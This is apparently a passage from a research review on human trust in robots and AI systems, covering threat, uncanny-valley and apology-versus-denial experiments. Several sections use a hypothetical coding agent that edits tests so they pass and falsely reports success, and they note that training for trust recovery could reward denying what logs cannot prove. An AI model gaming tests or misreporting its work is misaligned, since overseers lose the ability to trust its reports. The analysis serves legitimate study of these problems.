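In *Stay back, clever thing* (2019), researchers invited 125 people to interact with a virtual-reality agent that participants believed was a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. In their model, people feel threatened when they fear for their immediate physical safety or for human uniqueness, and this makes them less willing to accept the technology. Participants' control over the situation and their attitudes to human uniqueness both predicted how threatened they felt, and feeling threatened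 was related to stronger aversion.

That support is correlational, as the paper acknowledges. A participant who was anxious from the start might have reported little control, a strong sense of threat and dislike of the agent without any of these causing the others. An experiment could test whether a lack of control causes the threat and dislike by giving only some participants a button that stops the agent, while keeping the agent's abilities the same for everyone.

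### Threatened human uniqueness

Some of the unease about capable machines may come from comparing them with human beings. *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues, 2016) tested this on 311 Americans, who each watched a four-minute documentary-style video that included an interview with one of two robots. One was Geminoid HI-2, an android with skin, hair and clothes, built to resemble its engineer. The other was NAO, which has a human shape but looks obviously mechanical.

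In every version, participants learned that the new generation of robots could lift weights and play tennis and chess. In half of them, the robot and the narrator added that these robots could do such things better than humans. Participants then rated how far robots in general threatened jobs and safety, and how far they threatened human uniqueness, from 1 to 7:

| Robot in the video | Said to outperform humans | Threat to jobs, safety and resources | Threat to human uniqueness |
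|---|---|---|---|
| Android | Yes | 4.88 | 4.56 |
| Android | No comparison given | 4.33 | 3.87 |
| Humanoid | Yes | 4.25 | 3.65 |
| Humanoid | No comparison given | 4.49 | 3.74 |

With the android, the claim of superior ability raised both kinds of threat by about 0.4 standard deviations and lowered support for robotics research from 5.94 to 5.12 on a 10-point scale. With the humanoid, the same claim made no statistically significant difference to any of these ratings. Ability mattered only when the robot also looked very humanlike, although Yogeeswaran and colleagues had expected it to matter on its own. They suggest that people regard a mechanical-looking robot as a tool, however well it performs.

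This result counts against the simple idea that people dislike being outdone by machines. But the experiment may understate the effect of skill, because both groups knew that the robots were capable and only the comparison with humans varied. It also used just one robot of each kind, and the researchers acknowledge that the android and the humanoid may have differed in how friendly or repulsive people found them, as well as in how human they looked.

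The two kinds of threat were hard to separate because people who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too (r = 0.65). Someone who expects a robot to take their job may well also feel that it makes them less special. Złotowski and colleagues found that realistic threat was often the better predictor of attitudes. Together, these findings suggest that worries about human uniqueness may be secondary to more practical ones. It is unclear how well this applies to a coding agent or a chatbot, because neither has a body that could be mistaken for a person's. Their fluent language might have a similar effect, but the robot videos did not test that.

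### Apparent mind

Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner argued in 2012 that humanlike machines unnerve people when they seem able to feel. They drew on a distinction between two aspects of mind, agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel and sense). Their argument implies that skill at planning, such as a chess program's, should disturb people less than apparent fear or pain.

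In *Mind-Reading Machines*, Grundke, Stein and Appel (2024) cite theory and research, including Gray and Wegner's, suggesting that negative reactions to humanlike robots depend strongly on whether people perceive a humanlike mind in them. They also report that by age nine, how scary children find robots depends on whether they attribute such a mind to the robots.

This condition applies to competence only when the skill looks like feeling. A chatbot that responds to a user's distress in just the right words might seem to have an inner life, while an agent that repairs a program would not. But in the experiments in the previous section, people who discussed their personal conflicts with a flattering chatbot trusted it more than a critical one. Those experiments did not measure eeriness, so the flattering chatbot's apparent understanding may have unsettled people without reducing their trust.

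Much of the wider debate concerns the uncanny valley, the hypothesis that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, except that liking drops sharply when the resemblance is close but imperfect and recovers when it is nearly perfect. *Improving Evaluations of Robots* describes support from studies using morphed images, which blend one picture into another, but notes critics' doubts that the results apply to real robots. A 2022 review and meta-analysis by Mara and colleagues found that no experiments with realistic humanlike robots had included any that scored high for human likeness. The predicted recovery is therefore poorly tested, and some researchers propose a cliff, a drop without a recovery, instead of a valley. These doubts concern appearance more than apparent feeling, but they are a reason for caution when a study uses a robot's looks to suggest a mind.

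Discovering that a machine has a harmful purpose may also lead people to see less of a mind in it. In *Robots As Malevolent Agents*, Swiderska and Kuester tested two opposing theories. One holds that people attribute more mental capacity to those who do harm, because harm seems to need an agent who intends it. The other holds that people deny mental capacity to wrongdoers. In three experiments with short texts, images and animations, participants consistently attributed less of a mind to harmful robots than to benevolent ones.

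If that holds for AI systems generally, a user who discovers that a chatbot was manipulating them may see it as more of a machine. On Gray and Wegner's account, it should then seem less eerie. The user would still have good reason to distrust it, so the discovery could reduce unease while increasing distrust.

### Calculation where people expect commitment

In the envelope game, people have reason to avoid a partner who calculates what he would gain by letting them down. A machine that makes moral trade-offs weighs one person's welfare against another's and may gain nothing itself, but many people object to this kind of calculation too. Berkeley Dietvorst and Daniel Bartels argued in 2022 that consumers expect algorithms to maximise some measured outcome, and that they object to moral decisions being made this way. Their participants also objected when human employees had been trained to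 maximise outcomes, which suggests that people dislike the decision rule itself, not only its use by machines.

Simon Myers and Jim Everett reached a similar conclusion about advice in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (2025). They found that people trusted both human and artificial advisers less when their advice was utilitarian, meaning that it recommended whatever produced the best overall result, even if this meant harming someone. People also expected artificial advisers to be more utilitarian than human ones. An AI system may therefore begin at a disadvantage, because people suspect it of using a method they dislike before they know what method it uses.

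This may be only indirectly an objection to competence, because a mediocre system can follow a maximising rule as faithfully as a brilliant one. A more skilled system might make matters worse by finding more ways to improve the total at someone's expense, but it might also find options that harm nobody. To tell which effect is stronger, researchers would have to vary both whether a system maximises and how well it does so.

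### What participants learned about the method

The experiments on the five conditions vary in how closely they resemble discovering an AI system's methods. Participants usually received a description of an agent's abilities, character or independence, and few learned how it had reached a particular result.

| Condition | What participants learned | Main reaction measured | Whether they learned a method |
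|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful morals | A person's traits, or their conduct and goals | Overall impression or preference | In part, in the short stories |
| Loss of control | Whether robots could disregard commands | Perceived threat and attitudes | No |
| Threatened uniqueness | Whether robots outperformed humans | Perceived threat | No |
| Apparent mind | Signs or claims that a machine could feel | Unease | No |
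| Calculation | The rule behind a moral decision or piece of advice | Objection or distrust | Yes |

The work on calculation was the only research in which participants mainly judged the method itself. The experiments on control and uniqueness measured threat from "robots in general". They cannot show whether anyone would refuse to depend on the particular robot in the video, since a person may believe that robots will take jobs and still trust one to carry a tray.

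The DISARM experiment is still the strongest evidence from a recent language model. It did not vary how capable the agent was, so it cannot show whether the same manipulation would have bothered people less if done clumsily. A clumsy agent would also have changed their minds less, which makes it hard to separate dislike of skilled manipulation from dislike of its results.

### A deceptive robot that people enjoyed

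An experiment with a teasing robot avoids some of these problems, because people experienced the method directly and rated competence, trust, safety and pleasure separately. For *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) built a robot arm that imitated street vendors in Turkey, who repeatedly offer a customer an ice cream and pull it away before handing it over. The robot held a cone-shaped object at the end of a 55-centimetre rod and tracked the participant's hand. Its five tricks included bouncing the cone from side to side and swinging it away in a wide arc just as the hand arrived.

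The researchers analysed results from 90 participants. Each received the cone once directly and once after the tricks, in random order, and nobody had told them to expect deception. The tricks were short for a third of participants, medium-length for another third, and long for the rest. After each handover, participants filled in the second version of Malle and Ullman's trust questionnaire, along with scales for enjoyment and perceived safety.

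Effect sizes in this table are given as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that the type of handover explains once other factors in the analysis are set aside. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large.

| Rating | Change when the robot used tricks | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's competence | Higher | 0.06 |
| Robot's reliability | Lower | 0.50 |
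| Robot's ethics | Lower | 0.15 |
| Robot's transparency | Lower | 0.36 |
| Robot's benevolence | Lower | 0.27 |
| Perceived safety | Lower | 0.50 |
| Pleasure | Higher | 0.45 |
| Engagement | Higher | 0.42 |
| Participant's own competence | Lower | 0.62 |

Participants enjoyed the teasing robot more but trusted it less, probably in both cases because they couldn't tell where the cone would go next. Kim, El-Helou and colleagues explain the result with benign violation theory, the idea that people find a broken norm funny when it seems harmless to them. The theory implies that participants would have enjoyed the teasing much less if the robot had been holding a patient's medicine.

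The perceived safety scale comes from the Godspeed questionnaires, a standard set of ratings for robots. People rate how anxious or relaxed and how agitated or calm they felt. The scale therefore measures something closer to unease than to a belief that the robot was dangerous. Participants in this experiment seem to have felt both uneasy and pleased, so unease does not necessarily mean that people would rather be without the machine.

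The prices participants said they would pay for an ice cream support this reading. Overall, they would have paid the deceptive robot about as much as the direct one. Those who experienced the longest tricks would have paid more, $9.87 compared with $4.59, but answers varied so widely that this difference is uncertain. Either way, a large fall in trust did not make them value the robot's service less, perhaps because they had little to lose.

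The rise in perceived competence is the weakest of the results. It was statistically significant only when the researchers combined all three lengths of trick, and it would not remain significant under a strict correction for the number of ratings they tested. It is also ambiguous. The researchers think people saw the smooth evasions as skilful, so the ratings may reflect skill at dodging a hand rather than skill at handing over a cone.

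Even so, it was useful to rate competence and reliability separately. Both count towards performance trust, but competence rose while reliability fell, and an average of the two would probably have shown only a fall. The pattern also differs from the DISARM experiment, where ratings of honesty and ethics fell at least as much as ratings of performance. The teasing robot's reliability ratings fell far more than its ethics ratings, presumably because people recognised the deception as play but still couldn't predict what the robot would do.

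The largest effect was on participants' view of their own competence. Being outwitted by a robot made them feel less able, yet they enjoyed it, which is some evidence that people don't always resent a machine that outwits them. The study cannot show how long the enjoyment would last, because each person met the deceptive robot only once. Participants could also see the tricks as they happened and treat them as a game, unlike a user who finds an edited test file a week later.

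### When perceived skill goes with wider trust

People who think an agent is clever might also conclude that it is honest and well-meaning. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel* tested part of this idea in July 2026 with 270 American Reddit users. Each saw an AI assistant in a panel beside a discussion of COVID-19 vaccines. The assistant either only summarised the post or also added topic tags and a fact-check. It gave about half the participants a brief reason for its output.

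Participants noticed the extra functions, but these did not reliably make the assistant seem more intelligent, able, honest or benevolent. Perceived intelligence rose slightly (p = 0.043), but the rise was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. The brief reason had no reliable effect on any of these judgements either.

By a rough conversion to Cohen's d, the extra functions raised ratings of ability and integrity by about 0.2 each and ratings of benevolence by less than 0.1. The researchers had planned the sample to detect a medium effect, so the experiment could easily have missed effects this small. Displaying more functions is also a weak way to demonstrate skill, because a summary, three tags and a fact-check show that an assistant can do several things but not that it does any of them well. Participants had little opportunity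 to test the assistant and never talked with a live model, since Anthropic's Claude 4.8 had drafted its outputs in advance and the researchers had checked them.

Participants' own impressions were more closely connected to their trust in the assistant. Those who thought it was intelligent also tended to rate it higher on ability, integrity and benevolence, with standardised coefficients of 0.65, 0.49 and 0.36 respectively, where 0 means no relationship. Those who saw the assistant as more like a person tended to rate its benevolence higher (0.34), but this impression had little relationship with the other two ratings once the researchers had accounted for perceived intelligence.

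Participants gave all the ratings in one questionnaire after a single encounter, so a general liking for the assistant could explain these relationships. The relationships therefore do not show that perceived skill causes trust in an agent's honesty, but they do suggest that people ordinarily see skill and integrity as going together, and that a personlike machine does not always seem sinister. The average rating for being like a person was only 2.61 out of 7, so few participants can have thought the assistant had much of a mind.

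The setting may explain why this assistant's skill did not count against it. The assistant summarised a public discussion, had no evident way to disobey anyone, and gave users no reason to doubt its morals.

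## Experiments on repairing trust between people

People who are found to have let someone down often apologize, deny it or make an excuse. Psychologists call these attempts to regain trust "trust repair". Researchers who study robots and AI systems have borrowed designs and predictions from experiments in which people judge other people, especially the 2004 study by Kim and colleagues.

Earlier findings had differed on the best way to respond to an accusation. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which apologising restored cooperation better than denying did after someone had taken advantage of a partner. In another, a political candidate accused of sexual or financial misconduct won more votes and seemed more honest by denying it. Kim and colleagues suspected that the best response depends on whether the accusation concerns skill or honesty.

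### The accountant and the tax return

Kim and colleagues asked 200 students to imagine that they were hiring a senior tax accountant. The students read and watched a job interview, played by actors, in which the recruiter mentioned hearing from the candidate's last employer that she had filed a tax return understating a client's capital gains. In one version she had not known the tax rules well enough, and in the other she had done it on purpose. The recruiter had no proof. The candidate then either admitted responsibility, apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

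Participants rated her competence and integrity, how willing they were to put themselves at risk by depending on her, whether they would hire her, and how much responsibility they would give her. These are three of the average ratings, from 1 to 7:

| Accusation | Reply | Competence | Integrity | Would hire her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | Apology | 4.56 | 5.32 | 4.56 |
| Lack of skill | Denial | 4.46 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
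| Dishonesty | Apology | 5.74 | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Dishonesty | Denial | 5.62 | 4.39 | 4.45 |

The candidate seemed much more honest if she denied an accusation of dishonesty, but more honest if she apologised when accused of lacking skill. Willingness to hire her and give her job responsibilities followed a similar pattern, but willingness to take risks with her did not reliably do so.

Neither the denial nor the apology undid all the damage. In a pilot study, 71 other students rated the candidate before the accusation and again after it, before any reply. An accusation of dishonesty cut her integrity rating from 5.11 to 2.14. If the two groups are comparable, a denial recovered about three-quarters of that loss and an apology about a fifth.

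### What an apology gives away

An apology admits guilt and signals an intention to do better. A denial gives no such signal, but it may convince the listener that the speaker is innocent. Kim and colleagues argue that admitting guilt does little damage to trust after a lapse of skill but a great deal after a lapse of honesty, because people treat one dishonest act as stronger evidence than one poor performance.

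A simple formula captures the trade-off:

advantage of denial = (1 − g) × (belief if innocent − belief if guilty) − value of the promise to reform

Here g is the probability that the listener still assigns to guilt after the denial, and "belief" is the probability that the accused is honest or capable. In the coding case, the user's probability that the agent was honest fell from 0.90 to 0.23 after the discovery. If the user had only heard a rumour about the edited tests, and after a denial thought it as likely to be true as false, denying would leave the probability of honesty about 0.34 higher than confessing would, before counting any promise to reform. A failed repair lowered the probability of capability only from 0.70 to 0.59, so under the same assumption the gain from denying is about 0.06, which a fairly weak promise to do better could outweigh.

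The results support this prediction more than the explanation behind it. If an apology for lack of skill works by making people expect better performance, it should raise perceived competence, but the two replies produced almost the same competence ratings. The apology raised perceived integrity instead. Participants may have thought that admitting a mistake was honest. A machine that admits an error might also seem honest, but only if users see the admission as candid and not as a stock phrase.

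### Refusing to comment and shifting the blame

Some people neither apologise nor deny. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, tested this reply with 102 American graduate students, who watched a version of the accountant's interview, and 241 undergraduates in Singapore, who saw news reports about a chief executive. He had persuaded employees to take a pay cut by promising to give up some shares, but anonymous sources said that he had received them anyway. In one version he had known that the company could not take the shares back, and in the other he had not. These are the ratings of integrity:

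| Accused person and accusation | Apology | Denial | Refusal to comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant, dishonesty | 2.22 | 4.41 | 3.57 |
| Accountant, lack of skill | 4.98 | 4.21 | 4.17 |
| Chief executive, dishonesty | 2.27 | 2.81 | 2.49 |
| Chief executive, lack of skill | 4.70 | 3.99 | 3.60 |

Refusing to comment was never the best reply on this measure. Ferrin and colleagues draw on research suggesting that people believe a claim as soon as they understand it and reject it only later, if they have the opportunity and a reason. Because a refusal gives them no reason, the researchers expected it to do about as badly as the worse of an apology and a denial. This was broadly true for the chief executive, but for the accountant accused of dishonesty, a refusal came between the two. Participants in Singapore tended to see the refusal as legitimate (median rating 4.33 out of 7), but this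 did not protect the chief executive's reputation for integrity.

An apology can also shift some of the blame, for example by saying that the speaker was misinformed. Kim, Dirks and colleagues (2006), in *When More Blame is Better than Less*, showed 189 students videos about an accountant who apologised and either accepted all the blame or shifted some of it. Accepting the blame repaired trust better after a lapse of skill, while shifting some of it worked better after a lapse of honesty. The researchers suggest that a reputation for dishonesty is so damaging that even a doubtful excuse may be worth making. A company that says its agent edited the tests because training rewarded passing scores is also shifting some of the blame, and its explanation may well be true.

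The manner of a reply also affects how much trust it repairs. In *Denial and Empathy* (Bagdasarov, Connelly and Johnson, 2019), 240 students imagined confronting a boss whose misconduct had deprived them of a promotion or their colleagues of a bonus. The boss repaired more trust when he showed that he understood their anger, and he seemed markedly more honest when he combined this empathy with a denial. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation* reports an experiment with 368 participants on how organisations respond to ethical failures. An apology helped to restore trust because people found it more credible than an excuse or a refusal, although it also had an effect in the opposite direction.

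### Denial against the evidence

A denial may work only until evidence shows it was false. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 444 students the same interview followed by an official-looking ruling from the state accountancy board, which either cleared the candidate or found her guilty. For both kinds of accusation, participants trusted a guilty candidate more if she had apologised and an innocent one more if she had denied the charge.

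Lying about a mistake was especially damaging to a candidate's perceived integrity. When the candidate was accused of lacking skill and the board found her guilty, her integrity rating was 4.60 if she had apologised and 2.62 if she had denied the accusation. The lower rating was about the same as that of a candidate who had admitted filing the false return on purpose.

A later experiment seems to contradict the finding that denial fails when there is evidence of guilt. In *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017), 282 students at a Swedish university read two newspaper articles about an invented energy company accused of bribing foreign officials. In the weak-evidence version, investigations were continuing and the supposed recipients denied taking money. In the strong-evidence version, hidden-camera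 footage showed an official accepting a bribe from one of the company's executives. In the second article, the company either admitted the bribery and apologised or dismissed the accusations as groundless.

Fuoli and colleagues had expected apology to win when the evidence was strong. Instead, the company that denied the accusations got higher ratings for integrity and benevolence, and did about as well as the apologetic one on the other two measures. The table sets its ratings beside those of the accountant whom the board found guilty of deliberate misconduct:

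| Rating (1 to 7) | Accountant who apologised | Accountant who denied it | Company that apologised | Company that denied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 2.63 | 2.72 | 2.43 | 3.16 |
| Competence | 5.78 | 5.11 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| Willingness to risk | 2.90 | 3.05 | 2.46 | 2.61 |
| Would hire | 4.07 | 2.82 | n/a | n/a |

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found almost no difference between the replies in willingness to risk. A false denial hurt the accountant mainly in hiring, which has no counterpart in the company study. The studies disagree most clearly on integrity, where denial had an advantage for the company and almost none for the accountant.

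The strength of the evidence may explain much of that disagreement. When asked whether the evidence against the company was very strong, participants who had read about the footage gave an average rating of 4.84 out of 7, so many still had room for doubt. The accountancy board's ruling left very little. In the two studies, denial's advantage on integrity shrinks as the evidence gets stronger:

| Evidence of deliberate misconduct | Advantage of denial on integrity, in points |
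|---|---|
| Hearsay about the accountant | 1.66 |
| Unproven reports about the company | 1.15 |
| Hidden-camera footage of the company's executive | 0.73 |
| Official ruling against the accountant | 0.09 |

The formula above predicts this decline, because there is less to gain from denial as g approaches 1. But factors other than the evidence also matter, since in Singapore the chief executive gained only 0.54 points by denying an unverified accusation.

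The experiments also differed in timing. Participants judging the accountant heard her denial before learning that it was false, while those judging the company considered the denial and the footage together. Fuoli and colleagues add that the company's denial was confident and contained no details that participants could check. They also speculate that Swedes trust their justice system enough to assume that a guilty company would not dare to lie. Neither experiment varied these features separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

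### A prediction for discovered methods

In the coding case, the user has the edited file and perhaps a log of every command the agent ran. This evidence is closer to the accountancy board's ruling than to a rumour. If the user accepts that the log is authentic, g is 1 and denying the edit gains nothing. The agent has also already reported success, so the user, like the accountant's judges, hears a claim before learning the truth.

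Denial should therefore lose its advantage when logs prove what happened. If the accountant's results carry over to AI agents, an agent that denied a proven, deliberate edit would seem about as dishonest as one that confessed, but people would be less willing to employ the one that denied it. An apology would not restore the agent's reputation for honesty, since the accountant who apologised was still rated only 2.63 for integrity. If the agent had made a mistake, denying it would be much worse than admitting it.

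A log may show what the agent did but not why. Kim and colleagues emphasise that the tax return was equally wrong in every version of their study, and that only the description made the error a matter of skill or honesty. If a company's agent edited tests, the company might call it a bug while an angry customer calls it cheating. The experiments suggest that the company's apology will work much better if users accept that it was a bug.

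### How far the results extend

Nearly all the participants were students judging an invented person or company once, shortly after reading or watching a story. Many of them imagined having to supervise the accountant if they hired her, but misjudging her would have had no real consequences for them. They also never saw another tax return she prepared, whereas a user may see hundreds more of an agent's repairs. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which denial worked better than acknowledgement after longer interactions but worse after short ones. They doubt that a longer relationship would change how the best reply depends on the type of accusation, but they did not test this.

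The response that restores trust is not always the honest one. Kim and colleagues point out that participants penalised the accountant who falsely denied dishonesty only slightly more than the one who confessed, which gives guilty people a reason to lie. They suggest that managers place more trust in people who have been honest or less in people who have lied. Fuoli and colleagues likewise warn companies not to treat the findings of their study as guidelines.

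Trust restored by a false denial is badly calibrated. These results suggest that training a system to recover as much of its users' trust as possible could reward it for denying whatever could not be proved from the logs.

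## Experiments on repairing trust in robots and AI systems

In the tax-return experiments, an apology worked best after a lapse of skill and a denial after a lapse of honesty. Researchers have since had robots and chatbots give similar apologies and denials. These can only work the same way if people distinguish between a machine that fails and one that cheats, so some experiments also test whether people make that distinction.

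### Dishonesty against error

A fair comparison of moral and performance failures needs two failures that do equal damage. If a robot's lie loses a participant 100 points and its mistake loses 10, the lie may seem worse only because it did more damage. Rezaei Khavas, Perkins and colleagues therefore planned a search-and-rescue task in which a robot's moral and performance failures would be equally large (*Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot*, 2021). In the 100-participant experiment the group reported in 2024, the moral violation lowered trust more than a performance failure with the same consequences.

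Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don't Believe You*, measured the difference in behaviour. They had 82 people play a tablet game of ten one-minute rounds against Echo, a small humanoid robot. Players earned ten points for each asteroid they shot. Occasionally a player received a power-up, which could either blast every asteroid on the screen for 20 points each or immobilise the opponent for 15 seconds. Before the third round, Echo promised not to immobilise the participant, but it broke that promise during the round.

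Echo then exclaimed either "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" or "Yes! You're immobilized!", which made the same act look like a mistake or a betrayal. Participants got their own power-up in the next round. Blasting asteroids earned them about 90 points on average and immobilising Echo only about 58, so revenge usually meant a lower score. Participants were more likely to immobilise Echo when it had gloated, and the exclamation continued to influence their choices in later rounds.

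People may judge machines less harshly than humans for dishonesty. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, summarise a 2024 study in which Gene Alarcon and colleagues examined emotional responses to humans and robots. People judged a robot more negatively than a human for a lapse of ability, but less negatively for a lapse of integrity or benevolence.

That finding is compatible with the other two, because it compares robots with people and they compare a robot's dishonesty with its errors. Suppose, for illustration, that these failures cost the following amounts of trust:

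| | Error | Dishonesty |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 | 6 |
| Robot | 3 | 4 |

The robot loses more trust through dishonesty than through error, but it loses less through dishonesty than a person would. The gap between error and dishonesty is also smaller for the robot than for a person. This pattern would fit the theory section's suggestion that people who expect a program to behave the same way every time treat a single failure as typical. Kox and colleagues describe a related explanation, that people expect machines to be perfect and are more disappointed when a machine errs, but they note that recent findings on those expectations conflict.

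*How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), by César Hidalgo and colleagues, concludes more broadly that people generally judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes, according to Kox and colleagues' summary. Echo's exclamations are evidence that people don't judge machines by outcomes alone, because participants reacted differently to the two versions even though the outcome was the same. If they did, learning a machine's method would hardly matter once its results were known.

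### Apologies and denials from robots

After the third round, Echo either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied pushing the button and claimed not to know how it had happened. Participants who heard the denial were more likely to retaliate than those who heard the apology.

Denial did not help Echo after a betrayal, although it had helped the accountant. She denied an unproven rumour, whereas Echo denied something the participant had just seen on the screen, seconds after exclaiming about it. Echo's denial was closer to denying the accountancy board's ruling, and its failure supports the prediction that denial loses its advantage when the evidence is conclusive.

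Participants' answers to a trust questionnaire were more complicated, because the better reply depended on how Echo had framed the act. Kox and colleagues count the experiment among those in which denial works better after violations of integrity and apology after violations of ability, and they cite another robot study that found the opposite. The questionnaire came after seven more rounds, so a participant could have punished Echo for a false denial and later rated it fairly well. By then, Echo had also chosen to blast asteroids in the eighth round and left the participant alone.

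People's ideas about a robot's mind may account for some of the inconsistency. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, had 400 people work in a virtual warehouse, where a robot picked ten boxes and the participant checked each serial number. The robot picked the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth attempts. After each error, it used one of these replies, depending on the participant's group:

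- An apology: "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time."
- A denial, in which it claimed to have picked the correct box and suggested that something else had gone wrong.
- A promise: "I'll do better next time and get the right box."
- Silence.

A fifth group worked with a robot that made no errors. Before the task, participants rated how capable the robot was of having conscious experiences, such as emotions or pain, and of planning and pursuing goals. The researchers then measured how much trust changed around each error.

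People who rated the robot as having more conscious experience responded better to its apologies and denials. For each additional point on that rating, the change in trust was 0.44 points more favourable after an apology and 0.32 points more favourable after a denial. The rating made no difference after a promise (−0.01). Ratings of the robot's ability to plan did not detectably affect how well any of the replies worked.

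Esterwood and Robert conclude that perceived experience makes both apologies and denials more effective, but their figures support this better for apologies. Even when the robot stayed silent, each additional point of perceived experience was associated with a change of 0.15, perhaps because people who see feelings in a robot are more forgiving in general. The figure for apologies was reliably higher than the figure for silence (p = 0.025), but the figure for denials was not (p = 0.147). The researchers also measured perceptions of the robot's mind without manipulating them, so some other difference between participants could explain the result.

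The robot performed the same in every group that saw errors. It apologised three times without improving, and it broke its promise at the sixth box and again at the ninth. Any trust that an apology saved was therefore not based on better performance. Esterwood and Robert warn that people may trust an incapable robot because it is good at repairing trust. They also say that designers could make apologies work better by encouraging people to see a robot as able to feel, but that many scholars would call this deception.

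### When the explanation reveals a choice

An apology or a denial reveals little about how a machine reached its decision. The experiment by Kox and colleagues is the closest test of what happens when people learn the method, because participants learned it from the robot's explanation. In one version, the robot had made an error, and in the other, it had knowingly put the participant at risk to save time.

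The participants were 44 students, most of them Dutch. Each played a scout in two virtual military missions, with orders to inspect an area for enemy troops as thoroughly and as quickly as possible. Explosives were a known danger. A partner with a sensor led the way, and participants had to stay close to it. For half of them, the partner was a four-legged robot that they believed was autonomous, and for the other half it was a human soldier. An experimenter in the next room controlled both characters. Each mission went as follows:

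1. The partner gave its first instruction and then reported that they had avoided an explosive. Participants rated the partner.
2. The partner gave a second instruction, and soon afterwards an explosion went off a few metres ahead. It startled participants but did them no harm. They rated the partner again.
3. The partner explained what had happened and gave a third instruction. Participants rated it once more, before they knew how that instruction would turn out.

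In the error explanation, the partner admitted it had failed to advise the participant correctly and added, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the choice explanation, it said it had recommended the quickest route "because we had to keep moving". In both, the partner acknowledged exposing the participant to danger. Every participant heard one explanation in each mission, and the order varied.

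The questionnaire had 11 statements, which participants rated from 1 to 5. Four concerned ability (for example, that the partner was competent and effective in giving advice), three concerned benevolence (that it would act in the participant's best interest), and four concerned integrity (that it was honest and would keep its commitments). Reactions to the human and the robot hardly differed, so these averages combine them:

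| Explanation | Rating | After the safe start | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The explosion lowered all three ratings, ability most of all. The error explanation then raised all three, bringing benevolence and integrity nearly back to their starting levels. The choice explanation raised only ability, while integrity stayed about the same and benevolence fell further.

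In the final ratings, the partner that had made an error scored higher than the partner that had made a choice, by a rough Cohen's d of 0.2 on ability, 0.6 on integrity and 1.2 on benevolence. The method therefore had the most effect on whether participants thought the partner cared about them. This makes sense, because the partner that made a choice had honestly stated that it put the mission before the participant's safety.

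The rise in perceived ability is harder to interpret. Kox and colleagues had expected the choice explanation to restore perceived ability better than the error explanation, since a partner that chose the route had not failed to do anything. It did no better, perhaps because the statements were about the quality of the advice, and advice that leads someone towards an explosive is poor whatever the motive. Perceived ability rose by about half a point in both versions, but every group received an explanation, so it might have risen anyway as the shock wore off. The passage of time can't explain the differences in benevolence and integrity, because it was the same in both missions.

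Of the two explanations, only the error explanation included the words "I failed", which Kox and colleagues think may have made it an apology as well. It also gave participants something other than the partner to blame. In their written answers, some distinguished the partner from its sensor, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it. A company that blames its model's training data invites users to separate the model from its data in a similar way.

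The timing of the disclosure may have reduced trust in the partner that made a choice. Participants learned only halfway through the mission that their safety was not its first priority, and they may have felt that it should have told them before they set out. Kox and colleagues suggest testing whether announcing such priorities in advance would soften the reaction. In the coding case, an agent could warn the user at the start that it will change the tests if it cannot repair the program. The user could then forbid this, and would have less reason to feel deceived if it happened.

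Some of the trust that the error explanation restored was arguably undeserved, because nobody had replaced the sensor that missed the explosive, and it would be too weak to detect the next one. The choice explanation also gave participants a good reason for caution, since a partner that takes risks to save time will probably do so again when time is short. The fall in perceived benevolence therefore looks like calibrated trust, in Lee and See's sense.

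Participants could not check either explanation, which gives the partner an incentive to misreport. A partner that had deliberately taken the risk would have been rated about 1.1 points higher on benevolence if it had falsely blamed its sensor.

The experiment showed no sign that people forgive a robot's choice more readily than a human's, in contrast to Alarcon and colleagues' result. But it was a weak test of that difference, because each group had only 22 people and both partners were virtual characters that could speak but not listen. The human partner also did not seem very human, scoring 2.7 on a 5-point scale of humanlikeness, compared with 2.2 for the robot. Kox and colleagues also caution that their sample was too small to settle how the explanations affected each rating, and that soldiers might accept a risk to themselves more easily than students would.

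### Explanations in a chatbot's apology

Chatbots often apologise and explain in the same message. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people which kinds of apology they preferred. Participants read conversations between a chatbot and a user called Alice, who had noticed a mistake, and repeatedly chose between two of these three replies:

- A rote apology, which was simply "I'm sorry".
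- An empathic apology, which described how the mistake might have affected Alice.
- An explanatory apology, which gave the cause of the mistake.

Each apology came with the same correction, and Alice was always satisfied with it. Participants preferred explanatory apologies overall, but the preference depended on the mistake:

| Mistake | Preferred apology | How clear the preference was |
|---|---|---|
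| Wrong reservation time | Explanatory, then empathic, then rote | All three differences were statistically significant |
| Suggesting nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem-solving | Empathic | Clearly ahead of the other two, which did not differ reliably |
| Inventing an academic reference | Explanatory had a slight lead | No difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons |

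The chatbot explained the reservation error by saying that it had overlooked a time difference, which is a limited error that a user can watch for. It explained the invented reference by saying that it generates responses from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time. That explanation applies to every reference the chatbot gives, including the one it offered as a correction. The explanation is informative but gives users little reason for confidence, which may be why participants did not clearly prefer it.

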